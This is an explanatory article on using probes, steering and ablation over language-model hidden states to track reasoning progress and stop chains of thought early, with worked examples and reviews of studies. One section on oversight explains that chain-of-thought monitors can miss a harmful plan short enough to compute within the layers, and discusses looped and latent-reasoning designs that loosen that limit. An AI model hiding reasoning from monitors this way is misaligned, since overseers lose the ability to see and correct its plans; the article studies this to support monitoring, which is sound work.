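# Monitoring Internal Representations to Track and Limit Long Reasoning in Language Models

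## What is long reasoning, and how can it be watched from inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Many of the strongest models now write out a long stretch of working before they answer. They try an approach, check it, and sometimes drop it and begin again. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It is only part of the computation. For every token, the network also calculates thousands of numbers that users don't see. Monitoring internal representations means using those numbers to find out how far the reasoning has got, whether it has already settled on an answer, and whether it is heading towards something harmful.

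### Tokens, layers and hidden states

To produce one token, the model processes the whole text so far, including the prompt, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

The network itself is a stack of layers. At the bottom, each token of the text becomes a list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from that list and adds the result to it. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does this in two moves. Attention fetches information from the lists at earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then works on one token's list alone. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, give the update for one layer, which comes to this if one leaves out some rescaling:

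x′ = x + attention(x, lists at earlier tokens)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it, so the list works as a running total. It is called the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as a memory that all the layers share. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token is a hidden state, or activation. In the earliest layers, a hidden state encodes little more than the token at that position. The middle layers do the main processing, and after the last layer, multiplying the hidden state by a fixed matrix gives a score for each possible next token.

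Qwen3-4B, a small open model used in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), has 36 layers, and each layer's hidden state is a list of 2,560 numbers. The model therefore computes about 92,000 hidden-state numbers for every token.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write many intermediate steps before its final answer. The training mostly rewards the answer, so the steps can take whatever form helps to reach it. Special markers open and close the reasoning, and the answer follows. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists typical lengths for models running without restraint of about 1,200 tokens for a grade-school word problem and more than 20,000 for a problem from a hard mathematics competition.

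### Two directions of serial computation

In some problems, each step depends on the result of the previous one. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, you would ordinarily need to get 21 before 42, and 42 before 49. A language model can chain such steps in two directions.

A model can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 step by step in its text, or across its layers at a single token. In the text, it writes "4 + 17 = 21", takes the 21 back in as input, writes "21 × 2 = 42", and so on to 49, so anyone can check the working. Across the layers, lower layers compute 21, higher ones double it, the last ones add 7, and the first thing the model writes is 49. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answers this sum without written working. There, the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words a hidden state disposes a model to say, finds 21, 42 and 49 at successively higher layers. The steps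 are the same as in the written version, but this is unwritten reasoning, so a reader of the output sees only the result.

A model can take as many steps along the text as it writes tokens, but only a fixed number up the stack, one per layer. Attention lets a later token draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, so a longer text allows more unwritten computation in parallel, but not a longer sequence of unwritten steps. Attention at a given layer can use only what the layers beneath it have computed at the earlier tokens, so each hop across the text also uses up a layer. In a 36-layer model, the signal reaches the top after at most 36 hops and can return to the bottom only through a written token. A path that avoids the text therefore runs through at most 36 layers, while a path through 1,000 written tokens can run through 36,000. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer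 thus has to pass through the text somewhere, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading chains of thought on this fact.

A written token can also hold much less information than a hidden state. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls the token an information bottleneck. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 40,960 bits.

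There is a measure of the room that remains for unwritten steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines opaque serial depth as, roughly, the longest path through a model's computation that does not cross a point people can interpret, such as a written token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tighten the definition and count depth in elementary operations, each of which turns two numbers into one. For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they arrive at approximately

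depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 36 layers, 2,560 numbers per hidden state and a text of 32,768 tokens comes to 36 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,880. Doubling the length of the text adds 36 to that, or a little over one per cent.

All of this assumes the standard design, which developers can change. A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same layers several times, so its depth is the depth of one pass times the number of passes. It isn't necessarily deeper than usual, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once, but adding passes is easy. Latent-reasoning models feed a hidden state back in at the bottom in place of a written token, which removes the limit that the layer count puts on unwritten steps. In September 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI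 had used looping, or "recurrent depth", in part of its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has a limit on its unwritten steps, though possibly a higher one than its predecessors had.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that a longer chain of thought comes with more meaningful text, a longer path through the hidden states, and more computation. An experiment that changes the chain's length without separating these three cannot show which one makes long reasoning help. One way to separate content from computation is to replace the chain's words with meaningless filler, which removes the content but keeps the extra computation.

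### Probes

The basic instrument for reading hidden states is the probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to pick out one property, such as whether the model's current answer is correct. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

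p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the weights w are (1.5, −1), and b is −0.5. For the hidden state (2, 1), the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82, so the property is probably present. For (0.5, 1), the total is −0.75 and the output is 0.32.

To set the weights, researchers run the model on examples with known labels, save the hidden state for each, and adjust w and b until the outputs fit the labels. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this basic method, taking the hidden state at the last token of a sentence and penalising large weights to discourage the probe from memorising its examples. Training the probe does not change the language model. Researchers often train one probe per layer and keep the best. To predict a quantity, such as the number of tokens still to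 come, they leave out the sigmoid and use the weighted sum directly.

Goel and colleagues argue for a simple classifier because a more flexible one could score well by learning a complicated boundary that matches no single direction among the hidden states. If a weighted sum succeeds, the property already lies along a direction. Simple probes also need little compute. The probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses hidden states that the model already computes at one middle layer, so the developer doesn't have to run a second language model over every conversation.

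### AUROC and calibration

Researchers most often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random positive case a higher output than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.82 and 0.60, and two wrong answers 0.70 and 0.32. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

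AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs. Halving all four numbers leaves it at 0.75 but ruins the probe's calibration, since 0.41 is a poor estimate of the chance that the first answer is correct. A probe is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives 0.8, about 80 per cent are positive. The common measure is expected calibration error, which groups cases by output and averages the gaps between each group's average output and its actual share of positives, with larger groups counting for more. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of probes on physics questions, reports both this error and AUROC for the monitors it compares. Neither figure can be calculated from the other.

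Whether a good ranking is enough depends on the use. It is enough for a developer who wants to send the most suspicious one per cent of conversations to a human reviewer. A rule such as "stop reasoning once the answer is 90 per cent likely to be right" also needs either calibration or a threshold set by trial on similar problems. Any threshold trades misses against false alarms. By default, Goel and colleagues choose the threshold at which the share of positives caught exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. Their stricter alternative is the level that only one per cent of harmless cases exceed.

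### Steering and ablation

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the hidden state and seeing what happens to the output.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. Researchers often compute v from the difference between two average hidden states. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for example, adds and subtracts directions for behaviours such as backtracking, where a model abandons an approach and returns to an earlier point. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, and their average is (4, 5) in passages where the model backtracks and (1, 1) elsewhere. The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing by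 5 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). Setting α = 2 moves the hidden state (2, 1) further towards backtracking, to (3.2, 2.6), while α = −2 moves it away, to (0.8, −0.6).

Ablation removes the component along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

For (2, 1), the component v·h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2v gives (0.8, −0.6), the same point that steering with α = −2 reached. The results differ for (0.5, 1), where the component is 1.1. Ablation subtracts exactly that much and leaves zero, while steering with α = −2 overshoots to −0.9. Unlike steering, which applies the same push to every hidden state, ablation fits the size of the push to each one.

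The formula works only if v has length 1. With (3, 4) in place of (0.6, 0.8), it would send (2, 1) to (−28, −39), which is why *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) scales the direction before removing it. It removes the component at every token and every layer, because a later layer could otherwise write it back in. When a property occupies several directions, researchers remove a whole subspace by subtracting the component along each of a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does this with a single projection matrix. Ablation is easy to compute, but it is harder to determine what a change in the output proves about the removed component.

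### Why limit reasoning, and how

One reason to limit reasoning is that each token takes processor time and energy and makes the user wait longer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) notes that users of reasoning models routinely wait tens of seconds for an answer to begin. Some of this reasoning is overthinking, which means continuing to reason after further steps have stopped improving the answer. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes how a model can write out a full chain of thought for 2 + 3, or doubt and recheck a result that was right the first time.

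*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures overthinking by cutting a finished chain at the end of each step and having the model answer repeatedly from there. The earliest cut with the highest accuracy is the reference point. If accuracy on a 10,000-token chain peaks at 90 per cent after 4,000 tokens and falls to 80 per cent by the end, then the last 60 per cent of the chain was surplus and lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. This method needs a finished chain, so it can't reduce the computation spent on that chain. To stop the model early, a developer needs a sign of the reference point while the chain is still growing, and the hidden states are one place to look for it.

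The other reason is oversight. Developers run automated monitors that read chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, so that they can block an action or send it to a person for review. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the text to be informative. A model needs to write its steps down on hard tasks, and it tends to do so anyway on easier ones. But a model doesn't need to write down a harmful plan that is short enough to work out within its layers, and training can change its tendency to write steps down. Developers therefore have reason to limit unwritten reasoning and to interrupt a chain of thought that becomes dangerous. This can conflict with saving money, because a model trained to write less may skip the steps that a monitor needs to see.

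Developers can use hidden states to track or limit long reasoning in three ways. In tracking, they read the hidden states with a probe and leave the model's output unchanged. Stopping, or early exit, ends the chain before the model would have ended it and asks for the answer. Reshaping lets the chain continue but changes its content, either by steering the hidden states or by altering the scores of particular tokens. Tu and colleagues combine tracking with reshaping. At each paragraph break, a linear regression on the hidden state estimates how much reasoning remains, and when the estimate is low, their system lowers the scores of words that tend to start another round of reflection. Mistakes do more harm as the intervention grows. A tracking error produces a bad reading, an early exit that comes too soon gives the user an answer the model hadn't finished working out, and a badly chosen steering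 direction can spoil reasoning that would have been correct.

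## Can hidden states show how far a chain of reasoning has got?

The simplest thing to track is progress, the share of its chain of thought that a model has already written. After 2,000 tokens of a 5,000-token chain, progress is 40 per cent. Nobody can calculate this while the model is still writing, because the final length isn't known. A probe that estimated progress from the hidden states would give users a progress bar and developers an early sign of how much computation a request will take.

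### Building a progress probe

Researchers have a model solve a set of problems, keep the chains that ended normally, and label each token with its position divided by the length of its chain. In a 5,000-token chain, for example, token 500 gets 0.1. They then fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state, to these labels. They test the probe on new problems because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states and almost the same label, so a probe tested on its own training chains could score well by recognising those chains.

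Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, built such a probe for two open models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's chains. They drew 30 problems each from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems), and had each model solve every problem five times. The probe used the final layer. A small two-layer network did no better than the weighted sum, whose weights θ they call the thinking progress vector. Individual readings were noisy, but averaging recent ones helped, as did a small recurrent network that processes the hidden states in sequence. After training on MATH-500 alone, the recurrent network still tracked progress on GSM8K, with a somewhat larger error.

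Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, ran a much larger test, with one chain for each of about 25,000 mathematics problems from each of three small models. They cut progress into ten equal bins and trained a linear classifier to name the bin, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. They kept every chain longer than 16,000 tokens out of the training data, to see whether the probe would carry over to longer reasoning. Probes at a middle layer did best on the shorter chains:

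| Model | Accuracy, chains up to 16,000 tokens | Average error | Accuracy, longer chains | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 1.57 bins | 13.1% | 2.95 bins |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 1.43 bins | 25.2% | 1.60 bins |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 1.09 bins | 21.2% | 2.02 bins |

The accuracies are low, but a wrong prediction is usually close to the correct bin. For Qwen3-4B, the average miss is about 11 percentage points. A second version of the probe also received the hidden states of the last two tokens before the model's reply, which should summarise the question. Its accuracy was slightly lower on the shorter chains, at 34.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B, so adding the question separately does not help a linear probe.

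On the long chains, the probe for DeepScaleR-1.5B does worse than a constant guess. It misses by 2.95 bins on average, while always guessing the fifth bin would miss by 2.5.

### What a reading is worth in tokens

To turn a progress reading p at token t into an estimate of the whole chain, divide one by the other:

total length = t / p

If the probe reads 40 per cent at token 2,000, the chain should run for 3,000 more tokens and end at 5,000. But the reading could be off by ten points, which is close to the average error of the best probe in the table. The chain will end at 4,000 tokens if true progress is 50 per cent, and at 6,667 if it is 30 per cent. The number of tokens remaining is therefore between 2,000 and 4,667, a more than twofold range.

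The same ten-point error makes a progress bar least reliable near the start, when the user has the longest to wait. At token 500, a reading of 10 per cent also implies a total of 5,000 tokens, but the total would be 2,500 if true progress were 20 per cent, and it would have no upper limit if true progress were close to zero. At token 4,500, the same error in a reading of 90 per cent leaves a range of only 4,500 to 5,625 tokens.

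No probe could remove all of this error, because a model that samples its words at random can finish the same opening in many ways. To measure the unavoidable part, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cut 500 chains per model at six points each, let the model continue eight times from every cut, and calculated how far through each finished chain the cut fell. The eight values differed from their average by 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 6.5 for Qwen3-0.6B. The comparison with the probe is rough because these chains came from a different set of mathematics problems, but most of the probe's 11-point error for Qwen3-4B seems to come from the probe itself.

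A probe can also predict the number of tokens left. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared a probe that reads every hidden state with a countdown that needs much less compute, predicting the length once at the end of the prompt and then subtracting one for every token written. The probe was better by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the probe was off by 37 tokens on average and the countdown by 44, compared with 70 for always predicting the median. On OpenThoughts-1k, which has longer reasoning, the countdown was slightly better, at 129 tokens against 131. Most of the information about length that the probe uses in these models is therefore available before the answer begins, and reading later hidden states improves the prediction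 only modestly.

### A plan, or cues in the text?

A probe could predict progress because the model keeps some estimate of the work ahead. It could also, for example, read off how many tokens the model has written and compare that with a typical length. The count is easy to find in hidden states. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, could read the length of a finished response from layers as low as layer 2.

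Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested how well counting tokens alone could estimate progress through a chain. Their rule divides the current position by the average length of the chains on the same benchmark. On chains of up to 16,000 tokens from DeepScaleR-1.5B, this rule missed by 18.5 percentage points and the best probe by 15.7. On longer chains, both missed by about 32 points. On long chains from Qwen3-4B, the probe missed by 13.7 points and the rule by 36.7, though there were only 40 such chains. The rule also has an unfair advantage, because it uses average lengths that nobody would know until all the chains were finished. Counting therefore accounts for a good part of the probe's accuracy, and for all of it on DeepScaleR-1.5B's long chains.

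The probe might also detect the phase of the solution. Models tend to restate the problem early, calculate in the middle, and give a result at the end, so a probe that can tell these phases apart could roughly estimate progress without forecasting anything. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* that hidden states distinguish these phases. They had GPT-5 label passages from chains of thought with one of eight operations, such as extracting facts from the problem, recalling a formula, or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, a probe on the hidden states reached an average AUROC of 0.94 across the eight operations. A classifier given only the words of the passage reached 0.85, and one given only its position reached 0.72. Even on passages full of words typical of another operation, the probe reached 0.92.

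So the probe detects more than vocabulary. But the word classifier used only one passage at a time, whereas a hidden state draws on all the earlier text as well. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text must contain the information the probe recovered. The experiment shows that hidden states carry information about context, but not that they contain a plan for later steps.

Eisenstadt and colleagues also found that predicted progress tends to fall at words like "hmm", "wait" and "again", and to rise at "right", "so" and "okay". In one chain, it dropped sharply at token 665, where the model already had an answer but began solving the problem again by another method. A true progress label never falls, so the prediction was either too high before the drop or too low after it. The charitable interpretation is that the model had seemed nearly done and then took on more work.

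Merzouk and colleagues measured how the word "Wait" affects a probe's estimate of the number of tokens remaining. In 1,287 answers by Qwen3-4B to GSM8K problems, the word occurred 55 times, and the estimate jumped by 73 tokens on average as the model wrote it. At other tokens in similar positions, the estimate fell by 0.7. The jump could reflect a change in the model's internal representation of how much work remains. It could also occur because the probe learned a large weight for the word "Wait", since answers that contain it tend to be longer. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. All 55 cases also come from the half of the answers on which the probe was least accurate. A better test would compare a "Wait" that leads to a one-line confirmation with a "Wait" that leads to a page of rework. If the estimate jumps equally at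 both, the probe is responding to the word.

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues for something closer to real tracking, with progress measured in steps. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solved GSM8K problems under instructions to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and the researchers saved the hidden state just before each marker and just before the final answer. A linear classifier for each step could separate that step's hidden states from all the others, with accuracy above 0.9 at the better layers. The paper calls the regions these states occupy step-specific subspaces, and the region just before the answer the termination-related subspace. Classifiers trained on one version of the model mostly worked on the others. They also worked, with accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93, when the model could format its solution freely. Classifiers trained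 on shuffled labels reached 0.59.

That control makes the transfer look stronger than it is. Each classifier makes a yes-or-no prediction, and for most hidden states the correct prediction is no. In a solution with five steps and a final answer, always predicting no for Step 3 would be right five times in six, an accuracy of 0.83. The free-format accuracies for the second to fifth steps are between 0.83 and 0.88. Only the first step and the answer, at 0.93 and 0.92, are clearly higher, and the beginning and end of a solution are the easiest places to recognise from the text.

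The termination result has a similar weakness. In the version of Llama trained to reason, a classifier could distinguish the hidden state before the answer with over 99 per cent accuracy at the lowest layer, against 80 per cent in the ordinary chat version. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning training makes the approach to termination detectable in earlier layers. But a hidden state at the lowest layer encodes little more than the current token, so the classifier may well have recognised whatever token the reasoning version usually writes before its answer.

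### Pushing on the progress direction

If a model uses its progress estimate to decide when to stop, then raising the estimate should make it stop sooner. Eisenstadt and colleagues tested this by steering the model along the probe's weight vector θ, replacing the final-layer hidden state h with h + αθ. This raises the probe's reading by α‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. If ‖θ‖ were 0.05, setting α to 100 would raise the reading by 0.25, so a model 40 per cent of the way through would register on the probe as 65 per cent done.

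The chains did get shorter. The table gives the number of correct answers from the 32-billion-parameter model on 420 problems from MATH-500, when the software cut off each response at a fixed number of tokens:

| Token limit | No steering | Steering (α = 100) | Prompt asking for brevity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 36 | 100 | 53 | 148 |
| 1,024 | 154 | 201 | 211 | 256 |
| 2,048 | 278 | 284 | 316 | 300 |

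Most of the gain from steering comes from the model finishing before it reaches the token limit. With 512 tokens, the unsteered model gave an answer to only 38 problems. With 2,048 tokens, steering added six correct answers, while asking for brevity added 38. For the smaller model at 2,048 tokens, steering lowered the number of correct answers from 112 to 102. Eisenstadt and colleagues report that the error rate did not change, but by their counts the larger model's wrong answers rose from 2 to 12 at both higher limits.

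They conclude that the progress vector is an active control signal in the model. The place where they applied it makes that hard to accept. All that remains after the final layer is the fixed matrix, W, that scores the next token. Leaving aside some rescaling, steering gives

W(h + αθ) = Wh + αWθ

The second term doesn't depend on h, so it applies the same bonuses and penalties at every point of every chain. It probably discourages "wait" and "hmm", which go with low predicted progress, and favours "so", which goes with high predicted progress. Making "wait" less likely will shorten the reasoning whether or not the model represents its own progress. Tu and colleagues get a similar effect in DyCon by directly lowering the scores of chosen words. The steering is a workable way to shorten chains, but it doesn't show whether any part of the model uses the progress estimate.

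In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues intervened further inside the network. They followed the hidden states of Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models through whole chains of reasoning, on an arithmetic task and on GSM8K, and found that in a few dimensions the states trace a helix that makes exactly one turn per chain. If the states turned at a steady rate, they would be at 144 degrees when the chain was 40 per cent complete. The single turn is weak evidence by itself because of how they found it, which was by splitting the movement into waves. The slowest wave that fits completes one cycle per chain, and any gradual change from beginning to end will show up mostly in that wave.

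Their interventions provide stronger evidence. When they removed the attention heads that contribute most to the helix, the chains became significantly longer. Rescaling the speed of the turn changed the length of the output, and accuracy was highest at 0.85 times the natural speed. However, when they replaced the natural path with an artificial helix of constant speed, the model's reasoning collapsed. They attribute this to the same dimensions also encoding the numbers in the calculation. This makes the other two results harder to interpret, because an intervention that damages the arithmetic could change the length of a chain without affecting any progress signal.

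Sun and colleagues instead steered the model towards ending its reasoning. Their direction is the average difference between the hidden state just before the answer and the states just before earlier steps. Adding it to either the middle five layers or the last five makes the model finish sooner, and subtracting it makes the reasoning longer. Up to a strength of 0.4, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. From about 0.8, the model repeated the same steps, so the extra length contained no extra reasoning. Later layers process a change made in the middle layers, so its effect can't be reduced to a fixed list of word scores, as the effect of a final-layer change can. Even so, the direction could work by moving the model towards writing the answer, without encoding how much of the chain is done.

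### Why hidden states drift, and what that does to a probe

The hidden state for a word changes over the course of a chain of reasoning, even when the word stays the same. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The model was given Blocksworld puzzles, which involve rearranging stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking. In the Mystery version, unrelated words replace the familiar ones, so that "attack" might mean "pick up", and the model has to work out from the rules what each word means. Its accuracy falls from 96 to 35 per cent, and its chains grow from about 3,600 to about 16,000 tokens.

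The researchers added 14 sets of replacement words to the puzzle's original set and, every 200 tokens, averaged the hidden states for each action. Early in a chain, the hidden states for "attack", which means "pick up" in one set, had little in common with those for the words that mean "pick up" in other sets. They then grew steadily more alike until about token 7,000, where the change levelled off. Around the same point, the model typically stops examining single actions and starts combining them into plans. The new representations help the model somewhat. When the researchers took them from late in successful chains and mixed them into the hidden states between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of other chains, accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points at the layers where the gain was statistically significant.

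Reading the text seems to be enough to produce the drift. When QwQ's base model, which has had no reasoning training, processed the same chains, its hidden states shifted in much the same way, though a little more slowly. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the filler test described earlier to separate the effect of the text's content from that of extra computation. They replaced a 7-billion-parameter chat model's own chain of thought with either a row of dots of equal length or a chain about an unrelated problem. Neither improved what a probe could read about the correct answer. When they supplied a chain that another model had written about the right problem, the hidden states came to resemble that other model's. The meaning of the text therefore changes the hidden states in a way that extra tokens alone do not.

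A progress probe needs hidden states to drift as the chain goes on, because it estimates progress from that change. But its weights w are fixed, and they suit the pace of change in the training chains. If a new kind of problem shifts the hidden state h by an extra amount d, the reading changes from w·h to w·h + w·d. If w·d is −0.15, for example, the reading of 40 per cent at token 2,000 falls to 25 per cent, and the estimated length rises from 5,000 tokens to 8,000. Drift can also stop too early to be useful. In the Mystery puzzles, the hidden states of the action words settle less than halfway through a typical chain, so they would look much the same at 50 per cent progress as at 90.

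The label also matches hidden states poorly because it counts tokens, while hidden states follow content. If a model solves a problem in 4,000 tokens and rechecks it for another 4,000, its labelled progress rises from 50 to 100 per cent during the recheck, even though the content barely changes. Long chains with this kind of overthinking are therefore hard to label in a way that hidden states could match.

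Probes lose accuracy on new material. Merzouk and colleagues trained remaining-length probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Probes trained on natural-language problems beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 cases, while those trained on simple counting tasks did so in 2 of 28. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B that missed by 39 tokens on GSM8K missed by 200 on OpenThoughts-1k. Always guessing the OpenThoughts-1k median would have missed by 188.

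Drift may partly explain why the ten-bin probes did so badly on chains of more than 16,000 tokens, but a probe that only counted tokens would fail in the same way. No training chain was longer than 16,000 tokens, so the probe had no examples of later positions, and token 12,000 always had a label of at least 75 per cent. In a chain of 24,000 tokens, the correct label for token 12,000 is 50 per cent.

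## Can a probe tell when the model has its answer, and stop it there?

A progress probe counts rechecking a finished answer as progress. To cut the rechecking, a developer needs to estimate instead whether the answer the model already has is right. The possible saving is large. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52 per cent of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer.

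### A rule for stopping

A model working on a long problem usually states several answers along the way, checking or replacing each one before it commits. Probe-based early exit uses these intermediate answers as places to stop:

1. Split the chain wherever the model has stated an answer and is about to check it or try another approach.
2. Save the hidden state at the last token of each piece.
3. Give that hidden state to a probe, which estimates the probability that the answer just stated is right.
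4. If the estimate is above a threshold, end the chain and return that answer. Otherwise, let the model carry on to its next one.

Suppose a chain of 4,000 tokens contains four intermediate answers, at tokens 800, 1,500, 2,600 and 4,000, and the probe scores them 0.55, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97. The threshold decides where the chain ends:

| Threshold | Stops at token | Tokens saved | Expected share of wrong answers |
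|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 | 80% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 1,500 | 62.5% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 2,600 | 35% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 0% | 3% |

The last column assumes a calibrated probe, for which 7 per cent of the answers that score 0.93 are wrong. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how accurate the full chains would have been. If 100 chains all stop at a score of 0.93, 93 answers are right. Stopping loses four correct answers if the model would have got 97 right by finishing the chains, and gains three if it would have got 90 right.

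The difference has two parts:

accuracy lost = share wrong at the exit but right at the end − share right at the exit but wrong at the end

In the first case, for example, the model might have corrected five of its seven wrong answers and changed one of its 93 right answers to a wrong one, which gives 93 + 5 − 1 = 97. The probe estimates neither number, because its score applies only to the current answer and doesn't predict how more reasoning would change it. For the same reason, the rule doesn't shorten the reasoning on a problem the model can't solve. The scores stay low, and the chain runs to its limit.

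### Do hidden states show whether an answer is right?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built and tested this rule. They used QwQ-32B and five other open models, which had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH (the larger collection behind MATH-500), AIME (a much harder school competition) and KnowLogic (a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles). They trained a separate probe for each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, using the chains from at most 1,000 problems.

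The researchers split the chains by looking for words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the correct one. The probe, either linear or a small two-layer network, read the final layer. The researchers kept the smallest of the ten best candidates, which was linear in 15 of the 24 cases.

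Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 on new problems from the same dataset. They generally did better on larger models, and better on mathematics than on logic. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. It was lowest on GSM8K, at 0.05 or less for every model, and tended to be highest on AIME, which had at most 30 test problems.

The accuracy figures look weaker. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the probe classified 80 per cent of intermediate answers correctly, but about 77 per cent of that model's answers in the training data were right, so calling every answer right would have done nearly as well. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence, since a probe can't raise it by always guessing the more common case. The same caution applies to the finding that a probe can predict correctness before the model states its answer. A probe's accuracy was about 65 per cent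 a tenth of the way through the text leading to an answer, and 79 per cent at the end. The AUROC also rose over that text, so some of the signal comes early.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the rule to the Llama model on MATH, with chains limited to 10,000 tokens. Full chains were right on 88.6 per cent of the problems. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy and saved 19 per cent of the tokens. At 0.85, the saving rose to 24 per cent and accuracy fell to 88.2 per cent, or about two fewer correct answers in the 500-problem test set. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4 per cent.

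For comparison, they stopped every chain after the same number of intermediate answers, whatever the probe's score. This fixed rule got 82.5 per cent right with about as many tokens as the 0.8 threshold used. The probe therefore does more than shorten every chain by the same amount. But a fixed count is a weak baseline, because it allows as many intermediate answers on easy problems as on hard ones. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that chain length, answer form and problem difficulty also predict correctness, and the test didn't include a rule based on those.

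The researchers also cut the chains only after the model had finished them and Gemini had found the intermediate answers. A working system would have to recognise these answers as the model writes them.

### What happens to the threshold on new problems

To see whether calibration carries over to new problems, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the Llama model's probes on the other datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the expected calibration error:

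| Probe's training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, they mostly keep their ability to rank answers but are no longer well calibrated. The KnowLogic probe ranks AIME answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME (0.81 against 0.80), but its calibration error is three times as large. If an error of 0.3 came from overconfidence in high scores, an answer scoring 0.9 would be right only about 60 per cent of the time. A developer who used the probe on harder problems with the same threshold would see the model stop early often, with no warning that many of its answers were wrong.

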